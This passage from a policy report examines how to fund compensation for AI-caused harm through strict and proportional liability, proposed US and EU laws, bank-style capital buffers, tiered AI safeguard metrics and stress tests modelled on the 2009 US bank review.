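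Replacing fault with strict liability makes a firm more likely to owe money after a disaster but does not give it more money to pay with. Funding the compensation takes compulsory insurance, a capital buffer or a public backstop. Some scholars would also allow punitive damages after smaller accidents, to make developers pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens.

### When the total is known but the victims are not

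Strict liability also leaves victims to prove causation, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose a region has 1,000 cases of fraud a year, and the number rises to 1,400 when criminals start using AI. Statisticians are sure that AI caused the extra 400, but the fraudulent messages look the same whether a person or a model wrote them. Each victim's chance of having been harmed by AI is 400/1,400, or 28.6%.

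Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. The probability that AI caused any given victim's loss is 28.6%, so all 1,400 victims fail this test, and the developers pay nothing for the 400 frauds that AI added. If AI had raised the number of cases to 2,100, the probability would have been 1,100/2,100, or 52.4%, and every victim would have passed. With losses of $10,000 each, the developers would then have paid $21 million for $11 million of harm. Developers therefore pay too little when the probability is 50% or lower and too much when it is above 50%.

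Proportional liability pays each victim a share of their loss equal to the probability that AI caused it. Each of the 1,400 would receive 28.6% of their loss, or $2,857, for a total of $4 million, which equals the harm that AI caused. The law professor David Rosenberg argued for this rule in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1984. He was writing about toxic substances, where researchers can often show that exposure raised the number of cancers in a population but not which patients would have stayed healthy without it. Rosenberg wanted courts to apply the rule whether the probability was above or below 50%, and to handle claims collectively because a separate trial for each victim would cost too much.

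The California Supreme Court dealt with a different gap in the evidence in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her illness on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she could not tell which of some 200 companies had made it. The court ruled that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, each would owe a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the drug her mother took. A court could use both ideas in the fraud case. A developer with 40% of the market would then owe each victim 40% of $2,857, or about $1,143.

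Market shares were a reasonable guide in *Sindell* because the companies made DES to the same formula. AI models differ in how readily they help criminals. If two developers each have half the market, but one's model writes fraudulent messages on request nine times as often, that developer probably causes about 90% of the harm. A market-share rule would make it pay only 50% and the more careful developer pay the rest. A court could adjust the shares using tests of how often each model complies, though the developers would then dispute the tests.

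A common objection to proportional liability is that it pays the wrong people. In the fraud case, the 1,000 victims whom AI did not harm would receive about $2.86 million of the $4 million, and the 400 whom it did harm would share the other $1.14 million. Anyone who thinks courts exist to make wrongdoers repair the harm they did to particular people has good reason to dislike this. But the usual rule would pay those 400 victims nothing. A regulator who mainly wants developers to face the full cost of the harm will care more about the total than about who receives it.

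The baseline is harder to establish in practice. If fraud would have risen to 1,200 cases without AI, each victim's share falls from 28.6% to 14.3%, and the developers' bill halves. AI may also prevent some fraud. If it stopped 300 of the original 1,000 cases and caused 700 new ones, the total would still be 1,400, but each victim's chance of having been harmed by AI would be 50%. The rise in the total measures only the net effect, so a court would have to decide whether developers deserve credit for the fraud their models prevented.

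AI companies can also keep logs, which makes these cases different from most toxic exposures. Suppose logs identify 200 of the 400 victims whom AI harmed. A court could award them full damages, but it would then have to recalculate the share for everyone else. The remaining 1,200 victims include 200 whom AI harmed, so the chance that AI harmed any one of them is one in six. If the court kept awarding them 28.6% of their losses, developers would pay about $5.4 million for $4 million of harm. If logs mostly helped victims, developers would also have a reason to delete them, so the law would need to require developers to keep records.

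### Two proposals for strict liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers of frontier models should have limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat or the kind of target, such as critical infrastructure. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they had been careful, but they could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit the damage.

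Trout borrows the limit on liability from nuclear power. A legal cap need not make a firm more careless, because its liability is already capped in practice at what it can pay. Trout would set the legal cap well above that amount and make developers insure up to it. If the cap were $40 billion in the invented example, the $3 billion firm would have to buy cover for the other $37 billion. It would pay in advance for a risk that it could otherwise ignore, and an insurer that noticed the new safeguard could cut the firm's premium. He thinks that raising the cap much above about $200 billion would make developers offer less AI without making them more careful.

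His other argument for compulsory insurance draws on the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize is worth. Similarly, the AI developer that most underestimates the danger may move fastest and win the market. An insurance premium turns an uncertain future cost into a bill that even the most optimistic developer has to pay now.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill of July 2026 for American states, would go further on liability but do less to make sure that victims get paid. It declares that developing and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

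- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or build up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. This suits harm that is predictable only in total, because a developer could not escape the Act by causing 100 deaths one at a time. But the family of the first person to die cannot know whether the Act will apply until someone has counted the other deaths and linked them to the same developer. The incident reports that American laws now require would not provide this count. In the invented example, the small intrusions would usually fall below the thresholds, because they cost $200 million a year in total. The shared flaw would exceed them if courts treated its $40 billion cost as property damage.

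If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. This would help victims if the $3 billion firm had built on a richer developer's model. The bill exempts deployers, cloud hosts, universities and ordinary users, but only from liability under the Act, so a clinic could still sue a careless deployer for negligence. It also cancels contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability under the Act. The bill doesn't cap damages, but it doesn't require developers to carry insurance either, so a developer working alone with $3 billion would still have little financial reason to prevent the last $37 billion of a $40 billion loss.

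Both proposals depend on how the law defines a catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and over how much cover incidents of different severity require. The definition matters more under Trout's proposal, because only developers would be liable for events that meet it. A deployer could escape a lawsuit by arguing that the accident was serious enough to count as a Critical AI Occurrence.

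### What the developers have supported

An Illinois bill has nearly the same threshold as the Future of Life Institute's, but the opposite effect. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. It would protect frontier developers from liability when their models cause death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that developers would lose this protection if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. They would also have to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing this requirement.

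OpenAI backed the bill in April, saying that its approach reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, but later changed its position. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that a developer's state of mind typically doesn't matter when an activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

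Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that complying with federal safety rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. The framework would preserve the lawsuits that states already allow, but it does not call for strict liability or compulsory insurance, so in most cases a victim would still have to prove carelessness or a defect.

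By mid-October 2026, Anthropic had shared a draft bill based on the framework with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that this threshold did not absolve companies of liability and that the draft preserved state common law, the law that judges develop case by case. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this defence but rejects the draft, arguing that it would override state safety laws without providing the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had said should come first. Preserving common law would not necessarily protect a state statute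 like the Future of Life Institute's. The June framework had gone further, listing statutory claims among those that federal law should generally leave alone.

States can also sue developers under older laws. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that the case is about what the company told people, not whether the model is dangerous. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Cases like this may make developers more careful about what they promise, but they would do little for a stranger who never read the promises.

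### What European law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even when a criminal exploits the defect.

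The directive would not help the clinic in the invented example, because only individuals can claim under it. Victims must also show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. It is unclear whether a model that causes one intrusion in every 10 million tasks would count as defective, since few people expect software to be perfect. European law may therefore leave victims uncompensated for harm that is rare in any single use but certain to occur across all uses.

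In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to bring. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and presumed a causal link between a company's fault and the harm. *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* (Noto La Diega and Bezerra, 2024) argues that this was inadequate because large language models behave unpredictably and people increasingly rely on autonomous agents, and that the EU should move towards strict liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims that the product rules do not cover still depend on national law.

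### Disputes over strict liability

Supporters of strict liability say that developers should pay because they can do most to reduce the risk. Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar point about control in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Trout cites economic research finding that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that the companies using their models can do less to prevent it as the models become more autonomous. Strict liability also spares judges from deciding which precautions were reasonable in a field where practices change within months.

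Channelling all liability to the developer makes claims simpler, but it removes some of the incentive for others to take care. Deployers choose which systems an agent can access, and a victim such as a clinic can neglect its own security. A law could deal with this by letting developers recover money from careless deployers and by reducing payments to careless victims.

Another objection is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models create. If they had to pay for all of the harm, they might hold back models that would do more good than harm. Trout gives this as one reason to cap liability and keep premiums affordable. A government could instead subsidise useful models directly, which would avoid making injured people bear losses for benefits that others enjoy. The subsidy would appear in a public budget, but officials would have to guess which models deserved it.

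Liability may burden small firms more than large ones. A firm that performs 1% of the tasks at average risk should in principle pay 1% of the expected loss, but insurers charge extra when they have little data, and a small firm has to buy cover for small losses that a large one can pay from its own funds. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids much of this problem by applying only to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run. Trout argues that requiring every frontier developer to buy insurance would spread the risk and keep premiums down, and he cites scholars who expect the industry to become concentrated anyway. That expectation is only partly reassuring, because customers' losses are more correlated when they depend on fewer models.

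Strict liability is hardest to apply to open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These developers can't watch for misuse, repair every copy or withdraw the model after a disaster. Those who give the model away also can't recover the 10 cents of expected harm per task through its price. Unlimited liability could stop them from publishing capable models, and researchers and small companies would lose free tools that they can inspect and change. Supporters of strict liability reply that a model nobody can recall deserves more caution before release, and that if developers aren't liable, strangers have to pay for the damage a free model causes.

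The Future of Life Institute's bill has a separate rule for open models, which makes the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, or from models others derive from it, during the five years after release. The original developer would remain liable even if the safeguards were removed by a small company that is itself exempt from the Act. The bill does not say whether its general rule, which has no time limit, would still apply to an open model after the five years, and an insurer would want to know this before setting a price.

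The European directive instead excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. The company can pass the cost of insurance on to its customers, though a small business may be as unable to pay damages as a volunteer. If a criminal downloads an open-source model and uses it directly, no such company is involved, and the victim may be unable to sue anyone who can pay.

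## Setting capital buffers

A regulator can require a developer to build up a capital buffer in advance, which makes it more likely that the developer can pay if it is held liable. Banks have the most detailed rules of this kind. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, wrote the current version, Basel III, after the 2007–09 financial crisis, and national authorities apply it.

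### How a bank's buffers work

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits it has kept. The bank lends most of this money out, along with its customers' deposits. If a bank has $100 of loans, $90 of deposits and $10 of capital, it can lose $10 on the loans before it owes more than it owns.

The rules set the required capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk, so $200 billion of loans with a weight of 50% count as $100 billion. The Basel Committee requires common equity, the strongest form of capital, to be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets at all times. Three buffers come on top of this minimum:

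- The conservation buffer is 2.5% for every bank.
- The countercyclical buffer can be anything up to 2.5%. National authorities are meant to raise it when lending grows dangerously fast and to lower it in a downturn.
- The surcharge for global systemically important banks runs from 1% to 3.5%. It depends on a bank's size, complexity, links with other banks and business abroad, and on how hard its services would be to replace.

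A bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a countercyclical buffer of 1% and a surcharge of 1.5% would need $95 billion:

| Layer | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% | $45 billion |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% | $25 billion |
| Countercyclical buffer | 1.0% | $10 billion |
| Surcharge | 1.5% | $15 billion |
| Total | 9.5% | $95 billion |

Suppose this bank loses $20 billion and its risk-weighted assets stay the same. Its capital falls to $75 billion, or 7.5% of those assets. It still meets the minimum and can carry on lending, but it has used $20 billion of its $50 billion in buffers, so the rules now limit its dividends and discretionary bonuses. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) reports that eight of 13 surveyed jurisdictions tighten these limits gradually as a bank's capital approaches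 the minimum. The other five ban all such payments as soon as a bank falls below its combined buffers. Regulators introduced the limits because many banks had kept paying shareholders during the crisis. Lloyds TSB, for example, paid dividends from 2007 to 2009 equal to 167% of its losses.

### Buffers for the whole system

A microprudential rule is meant to keep an individual bank from failing, while a macroprudential rule is meant to protect the financial system as a whole. These aims can conflict. A bank that has lost money can restore its capital ratio by lending less, which makes that bank safer. But if every bank does this at the same time in a recession, businesses can't borrow, the recession gets worse, and the banks lose more money.

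The countercyclical buffer is macroprudential because it responds to risk that builds up across the system over time. The surcharge is macroprudential because it depends on how much damage a bank's failure would do to others, which the bank has little reason to consider.

AI developers could need a similar adjustment, because a shared flaw could exhaust all their funds at once. A macroprudential requirement would be higher for a developer whose model thousands of firms rely on, even if its record of small incidents were no worse than other developers'.

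### Evidence from Spain

Spain tried a countercyclical buffer, called dynamic provisioning, before Basel III existed. From 2000, banks had to set aside part of their profits in good times to cover losses that had not yet appeared on any particular loan, and they could draw on this fund when loans went bad. In *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, Jimenez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) studied how the scheme affected lending.

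When a weak bank lends less, the reason may be that its customers are also weak and want fewer loans. An earlier version of the paper, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues' *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (2012), addresses this problem by comparing loans to the same firm at the same time from banks that the rules affected differently. It uses a register of all outstanding business loans in Spain from 1999 to 2010 and examines three changes: the start of the scheme in 2000, a modest loosening in 2005, and a decision in late 2008 to cut the minimum size of the fund from 33% to 10% of the latent losses in a bank's loans.

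During the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer raised credit to firms by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. In good times, banks that had to set aside more reduced their lending, but firms borrowed elsewhere, and after three quarters the researchers found no drop in firms' total credit. The buffer therefore did little to restrain the boom, although regulators often hope that buffers will do this too.

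Spain did not assign the changes to banks at random. The banks most affected had different kinds of customers from the others, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. The study also compares banks with larger and smaller funds, so it can't show that the scheme protected the country as a whole. Spain's output fell by 3.7% in 2009, and unemployment rose above 23%.

### Why banks avoided using their buffers in 2020

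When the Covid-19 pandemic began, regulators encouraged banks to use their buffers and keep lending. The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) found that most banks stayed well above their buffers, partly because governments supported borrowers and regulators lowered requirements. This makes it hard to say what banks would have done under greater pressure.

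Researchers have looked for an answer in the behaviour of banks that were close to the line. If banks were happy to use their buffers, those with little capital to spare above them should have lent about as freely as the rest. The Basel Committee reviewed several such studies:

- Berróspide and colleagues examined 16 American bank groups and about 54,000 firms. Banks with below-median spare capital held back lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points and were 4.6 points more likely to end a lending relationship.
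- Couaillier and colleagues found that euro area banks in the bottom quarter for spare capital cut credit to companies by about 3.5 percentage points compared with other banks.
- Duncan and colleagues found no significant relationship in a broad set of American banks.

The Committee's own analysis covered up to 152 banks in 20 jurisdictions. Banks with more spare capital lent more, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the Committee controlled for characteristics such as size and profitability, which also reduced the sample to 126 banks. On balance, the evidence suggests that banks were reluctant to use their buffers, but it doesn't show how reluctant they were.

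Several motives could explain banks' unwillingness to use their buffers. Victoria Saporta of the Bank of England told a webinar that using a regulatory buffer might carry a stigma (Jones, 2021, for Reuters). Shareholders dislike losing dividends, and a bank may not know how much worse its losses will get. A bank also can't use some of its buffer in practice, because it needs the same capital to meet a separate limit on its total borrowing. *Macroprudential capital buffers* (Behn, Rancoita and Rodriguez d'Acri, 2020) warned during the pandemic that this unwillingness could harm the economy.

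Banks responded better when regulators lowered the requirement itself. The Basel Committee found that cuts in overall capital requirements supported lending during the pandemic, although the evidence for cuts in the countercyclical buffer alone was weaker. Lowering the requirement lets a firm use its capital without falling below the required level, which would make it look weak to investors. AI regulators should therefore specify in advance which events release the buffer. Otherwise a developer may treat the whole amount as a minimum and contest valid claims to avoid being seen below it.

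### Are the macroprudential tools really macroprudential?

Kress and Zhang, both law professors who used to work at the Federal Reserve, argue in *The Macroprudential Myth* (2024) that regulators changed their vocabulary more than their methods. They think most of the tools introduced after 2008 are enlarged versions of older rules for individual banks.

The countercyclical buffer is their clearest case. The Federal Reserve adopted it in 2013 and, when they wrote, had never raised it above zero, despite one of the longest economic expansions on record. An official who raises the buffer in a boom gets blamed at once for slower growth, while the benefit comes at an unknown later date, possibly under a successor.

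Kress and Zhang also criticise how the Federal Reserve calculates the surcharge. Its formula assumes that the damage from a bank's failure rises in proportion to the bank's systemic importance score, although the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the damage probably rises faster. The formula also caps the part of the score that measures how hard a bank is to replace, which lowers the scores of JPMorgan and three other large banks. Other American adjustments push surcharges up, and Kress and Zhang acknowledge that American banks end up with higher surcharges than comparable foreign banks. But they cite work by Federal Reserve economists suggesting that the international surcharge should be 3 to 8.25 percentage points higher. They make a similar criticism of stress tests, which examine each bank largely in isolation.

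Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor whom Kress and Zhang quote, calls the surcharge "clearly macroprudential" because its main purpose is to make a collapse of the whole system less likely. The legal scholars Enriques, Romano and Wetzer point out that the rule takes account of the network, since a bank with more links to others has to hold more capital. Another reply is that a system made of safer banks is itself safer, and Kress and Zhang agree that the reforms improved stability.

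The countercyclical buffer has also done better abroad. According to the Basel Committee, most authorities that had raised it before the pandemic released it when the pandemic began. Several have since decided to keep it above zero even in normal times. This counters the claim that the tool can't work, but it supports Kress and Zhang's account of why it often goes unused. A buffer that starts at zero depends on an official willing to slow a boom. The AI industry's growth is popular with investors and governments, so it would be safer to start with a positive buffer and let officials lower it after a disaster.

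### Holding money against AI harm

The most direct way to apply this to AI is to make developers hold money in proportion to the harm their models might cause. A regulator could sort models by capability and by how thoroughly anyone has verified their behaviour, and require developers to hold a percentage of the revenue from each class. Suppose the rate were 2% for a narrow model whose outputs a computer can check and 25% for an autonomous model that nobody can verify. A developer with $10 billion of revenue would hold $200 million if it all came from the narrow model, or $2.5 billion if it all came from the autonomous one. Since investors would rather use the money elsewhere, the developer would have a reason to make its models easier to verify.

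Revenue is easy to audit but a poor measure of danger. A developer that gives away a dangerous model has no revenue from it, and one that doubles its prices would have to hold twice as much capital even though its models were no riskier. Basing the buffer on estimated losses avoids these problems, but the regulator then has to decide how bad a year the buffer should cover.

Regulators usually answer this with a quantile, the loss that a firm will not exceed in a given share of years. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital for 99.5% of years, or all but one year in 200. In the invented industry from the section on estimating, the five developers' small intrusions cost $200 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the yearly total roughly follows a normal distribution, its 99.5% quantile is 2.576 standard deviations above the average:

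$200 million + 2.576 × $20 million ≈ $252 million

The developers can cover the expected $200 million through their prices, so the whole industry needs a buffer of only $52 million. The buffer should be somewhat larger if a few intrusions are extremely expensive, because the normal distribution then understates losses in the worst years.

The invented industry's shared flaw, which has a 2% chance each year of causing a $40 billion loss, is much harder to handle. It causes no loss in 98% of years, so the 97.5% quantile of its losses is zero, while the 99.5% quantile is $40 billion. A regulator who raised the standard from 97.5% to 99.5% would go from requiring no capital to requiring 40 times the industry's expected loss.

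An alternative is the average loss in the tail, which statisticians call expected shortfall. Basel's newer rules for losses on traded assets use the average over the worst 2.5% of cases. For the shared flaw, the worst 2.5% of years consist of the 2% in which the flaw causes its loss and another 0.5% in which it doesn't:

(2% × $40 billion + 0.5% × $0) / 2.5% = $32 billion

This measure does not jump in the same way, which matters a great deal for AI because the 2% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction (see the section on estimating).

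| Invented example: yearly chance of the shared flaw | 97.5% quantile | Average of worst 2.5% of years | 99.5% quantile | Average of worst 0.5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0 | $3.2 billion | $0 | $16 billion |
| 2% | $0 | $32 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 20% | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |

A quantile also doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. If the flaw cost $400 billion instead of $40 billion, the 97.5% quantile would still be zero, while the average of the worst 2.5% of years would rise to $320 billion.

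Measuring firms one at a time can also leave the industry without a buffer. Suppose each of the five developers has a separate flaw with an independent 2% chance of causing a $40 billion loss. Each developer's 97.5% quantile is zero, so none is required to hold a buffer. But the chance that at least one flaw causes its loss is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%, so the industry's 97.5% quantile is at least $40 billion. Every firm passes while the system has nothing in reserve, which is Kress and Zhang's complaint. The average tail loss avoids this problem because the sum of the firms' separate figures is never lower than the figure for the whole industry.

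For an AI regime, the average tail loss is the better measure of how much risk a developer adds, but it does not determine how much money to hold. A buffer of $32 billion would still fall $8 billion short if the shared flaw caused its loss, because $32 billion is an average and not the loss in any one year.

Holding enough capital would also be expensive. Suppose money in safe assets costs the developers 5% a year more than it earns. A $52 million buffer would cost them $2.6 million a year, while a $40 billion buffer would cost $2 billion a year, twice the industry's expected loss. Each developer's share of the larger buffer would be $8 billion, and one of them is worth only $3 billion. Buffers are a cheap way to cover the small intrusions, but most of the money for the shared flaw would have to come from somewhere else.

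### Tightening safeguards as capability grows

A buffer can consist of safeguards instead of money. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system in which riskier models need more testing, more audits and tighter restrictions, much as riskier loans need more capital. It would apply first to models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable and the least regulated. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to a government coordinator, and three metrics would determine the safeguards.

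Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, where 1 is the most widely deployed model. Mehta sets a small minimum R for models above a certain level of capability, because a model in a sealed test environment would otherwise score close to zero.

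Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = Σ (h × ι × α)

For each group of testers, h is the number of hours, ι (iota) is a weight for independence from the developer, and α (alpha) is a weight for access. α is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to fine-tune it (train it further), 0.4 for generous access through a programming interface, and 0.2 for ordinary outside access.

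The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. Mehta describes what the score should combine but gives no formula.

Mehta works through a hypothetical Model X, which 400 researchers use inside a large laboratory. Its training took 3 × 10^26 computing operations, and multiplying this by its estimated autonomy of 0.70 and estimated reach of 0.15 gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the laboratory has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so the autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and the reach as high as 0.25. The rule uses these upper estimates, which give an ECAR of 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it because the laboratory's disclosure was incomplete.

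The testing record falls short too:

| Who tested Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of at least 0.75. Model X falls short on both, with 588 hours and an ARS of 0.62, so the laboratory would have to restrict the model's network access and stop it from writing code that feeds into other systems until an independent audit. The laboratory also could not give the model more users or tools, and would have to arrange an independent evaluation. These thresholds and weights are illustrative, and a pilot would need to replace them with tested values.

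The weights give the laboratory a reason to use outside testers and to give them full access. To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, the laboratory could have its own team test for another 1,373 hours, or have the national institute test for 1,030 hours through the programming interface or 412 hours with full access. But hours measure effort, and a thousand hours of repeating old attacks might find nothing new. Mehta therefore suggests discounting tests that overlap.

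The proposal also has a countercyclical part. A Capability Surge Index would track how fast total ECAR was rising across the most important laboratories, along with results from dangerous-capability tests and standard benchmarks. If the index rose quickly, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten requirements for everyone. A similar measure of credit growth guides the countercyclical buffer for banks.

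The ECAR formula has a weakness that could undermine this. Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the industry's current leaders, so the scale moves with the industry, which Mehta considers an advantage. Suppose a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it. If the scale is proportional, Model X's autonomy score halves, its upper ECAR falls to 3.2 × 10^25, and it drops out of the strictest tier, although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. Requirements for older models would loosen as the industry became more dangerous. A fixed scale, or thresholds that moved with the leaders, would avoid this.

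### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

When a borrower defaults, the bank's assets shrink and its capital absorbs the loss without anyone having to sue. A developer's capital doesn't compensate a clinic for a break-in unless the law makes the developer pay, so a buffer for AI harm needs a rule about who can claim from it. It also needs stricter rules than banks have about how the money is held. A developer could have plenty of capital but have it all invested in chips and data centres that would be hard to sell after a disaster. Money meant for victims would have to be in safe assets that other creditors can't reach, and the developer then couldn't use it to stay in business. A regulator who wants victims paid and an important developer kept running may have to require two separate funds.

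The safeguards in Mehta's proposal have the opposite limitation. They might prevent the break-in, but a developer can't pay a clinic with testing hours.

Firms can also manipulate risk weights. Banks may use their own models to calculate some of their risk-weighted assets, and Mehta notes that they have chosen assumptions that make the total look smaller. Basel's latest rules limit this by setting an output floor, which keeps a bank's total from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $1,000 billion and the bank's model gives $600 billion, the bank must use $725 billion. At a 9.5% capital requirement, it must then hold about $69 billion in capital instead of $57 billion, which is still well below the $95 billion that the standard method would require.

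Mehta proposes similar protections for AI: standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's figures and the standard ones, and outside audits. These would help, but bank auditors can check figures against loan contracts and payments, and Mehta acknowledges that AI capability has no equivalent records. Mehta also acknowledges that markets don't continuously reprice a laboratory's risk, that AI changes within weeks or months, and that no central bank can rescue the system if a misaligned model spreads. Ratios that look precise could therefore give false assurance. Mehta would treat the metrics as rough and correct them through pilot exercises, which is reasonable for a trial but a weak basis for deciding that a model is safe.

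Holding a reserve does not in itself prevent harm. Its effect on safety depends on whether safer developers may hold less, which depends on the risk measure used to set the reserve. The section on liability described a safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of the shared flaw from 2% to 1%. A regulator using the 99.5% quantile would require $40 billion with or without the safeguard. If the regulator instead used the average loss in the worst 2.5% of years, the safeguard would reduce the requirement from $32 billion to $16 billion. At a holding cost of 5%, that would save $800 million a year, giving developers that had to hold the full amount a strong financial reason to install the safeguard. They would have a similar reason to persuade the regulator that the chance had halved even if it had not.

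## Running stress tests

Every buffer formula in the previous section needed a probability for the shared flaw, and estimates of that probability could be wrong by a factor of ten. A stress test does not need the probability, because the regulator assumes the event has already happened.

Bank regulators write a severe scenario and apply it to every large bank at once. They project each bank's losses and the income and capital available to absorb them, then compare the remaining capital with a required minimum. They publish the results and require any bank that falls short to raise more capital. Testing all the banks together lets regulators add up the shortfalls and see whether several banks are counting on the same investors to rescue them.

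### The 2009 test of 19 banks

In early 2009, investors could not tell which American banks had enough capital to get through the recession. The Federal Reserve and other regulators responded by testing the 19 largest. In his speech *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke (2009) called the simultaneous review unprecedented.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) reports that the regulators set out two scenarios for the next two years. One followed the consensus economic forecast, and the other, called "more adverse", assumed a deeper and longer recession. The regulators suggested a range of loss rates for each kind of loan. In the more adverse scenario, these were 3–4% for prime mortgages and 21–28% for subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. A bank with $100 billion of prime and $20 billion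 of subprime mortgages would therefore start from an estimated loss of $7.2 billion to $9.6 billion. Banks could use other rates if they had evidence for them, and the regulators compared the banks' estimates with their own benchmarks.

The projected losses came to 9.1% of all the banks' loans over two years, more than American banks lost in the worst years of the 1930s.

| More adverse scenario, 19 banks | $ billion |
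|---|---|
| Projected losses, 2009–10 | 599.2 |
| Income available to absorb them, after additions to loan-loss reserves | 362.9 |
| Capital shortfall at ten banks, as of the end of 2008 | 185.0 |
| Part of the shortfall that those banks had already covered by May 2009 | 110.4 |
| Capital they still had to find | 74.6 |

To pass, a bank needed Tier 1 capital above 6% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010, and common equity above 4%. Tier 1 capital is a broader measure that includes preferred shares. The ten banks fell short almost entirely on common equity, which absorbs losses before preferred shares do.

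Regulators gave these banks 30 days to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. That month, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that the banks had issued $39 billion of new shares, converted $23 billion of preferred shares into common ones, and added another $9 billion to their common equity by selling businesses and assets. Better-than-expected earnings and smaller measures brought the total increase to more than $77 billion. Nine banks met their targets, and the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, turned to the Treasury's rescue programme for the car industry.

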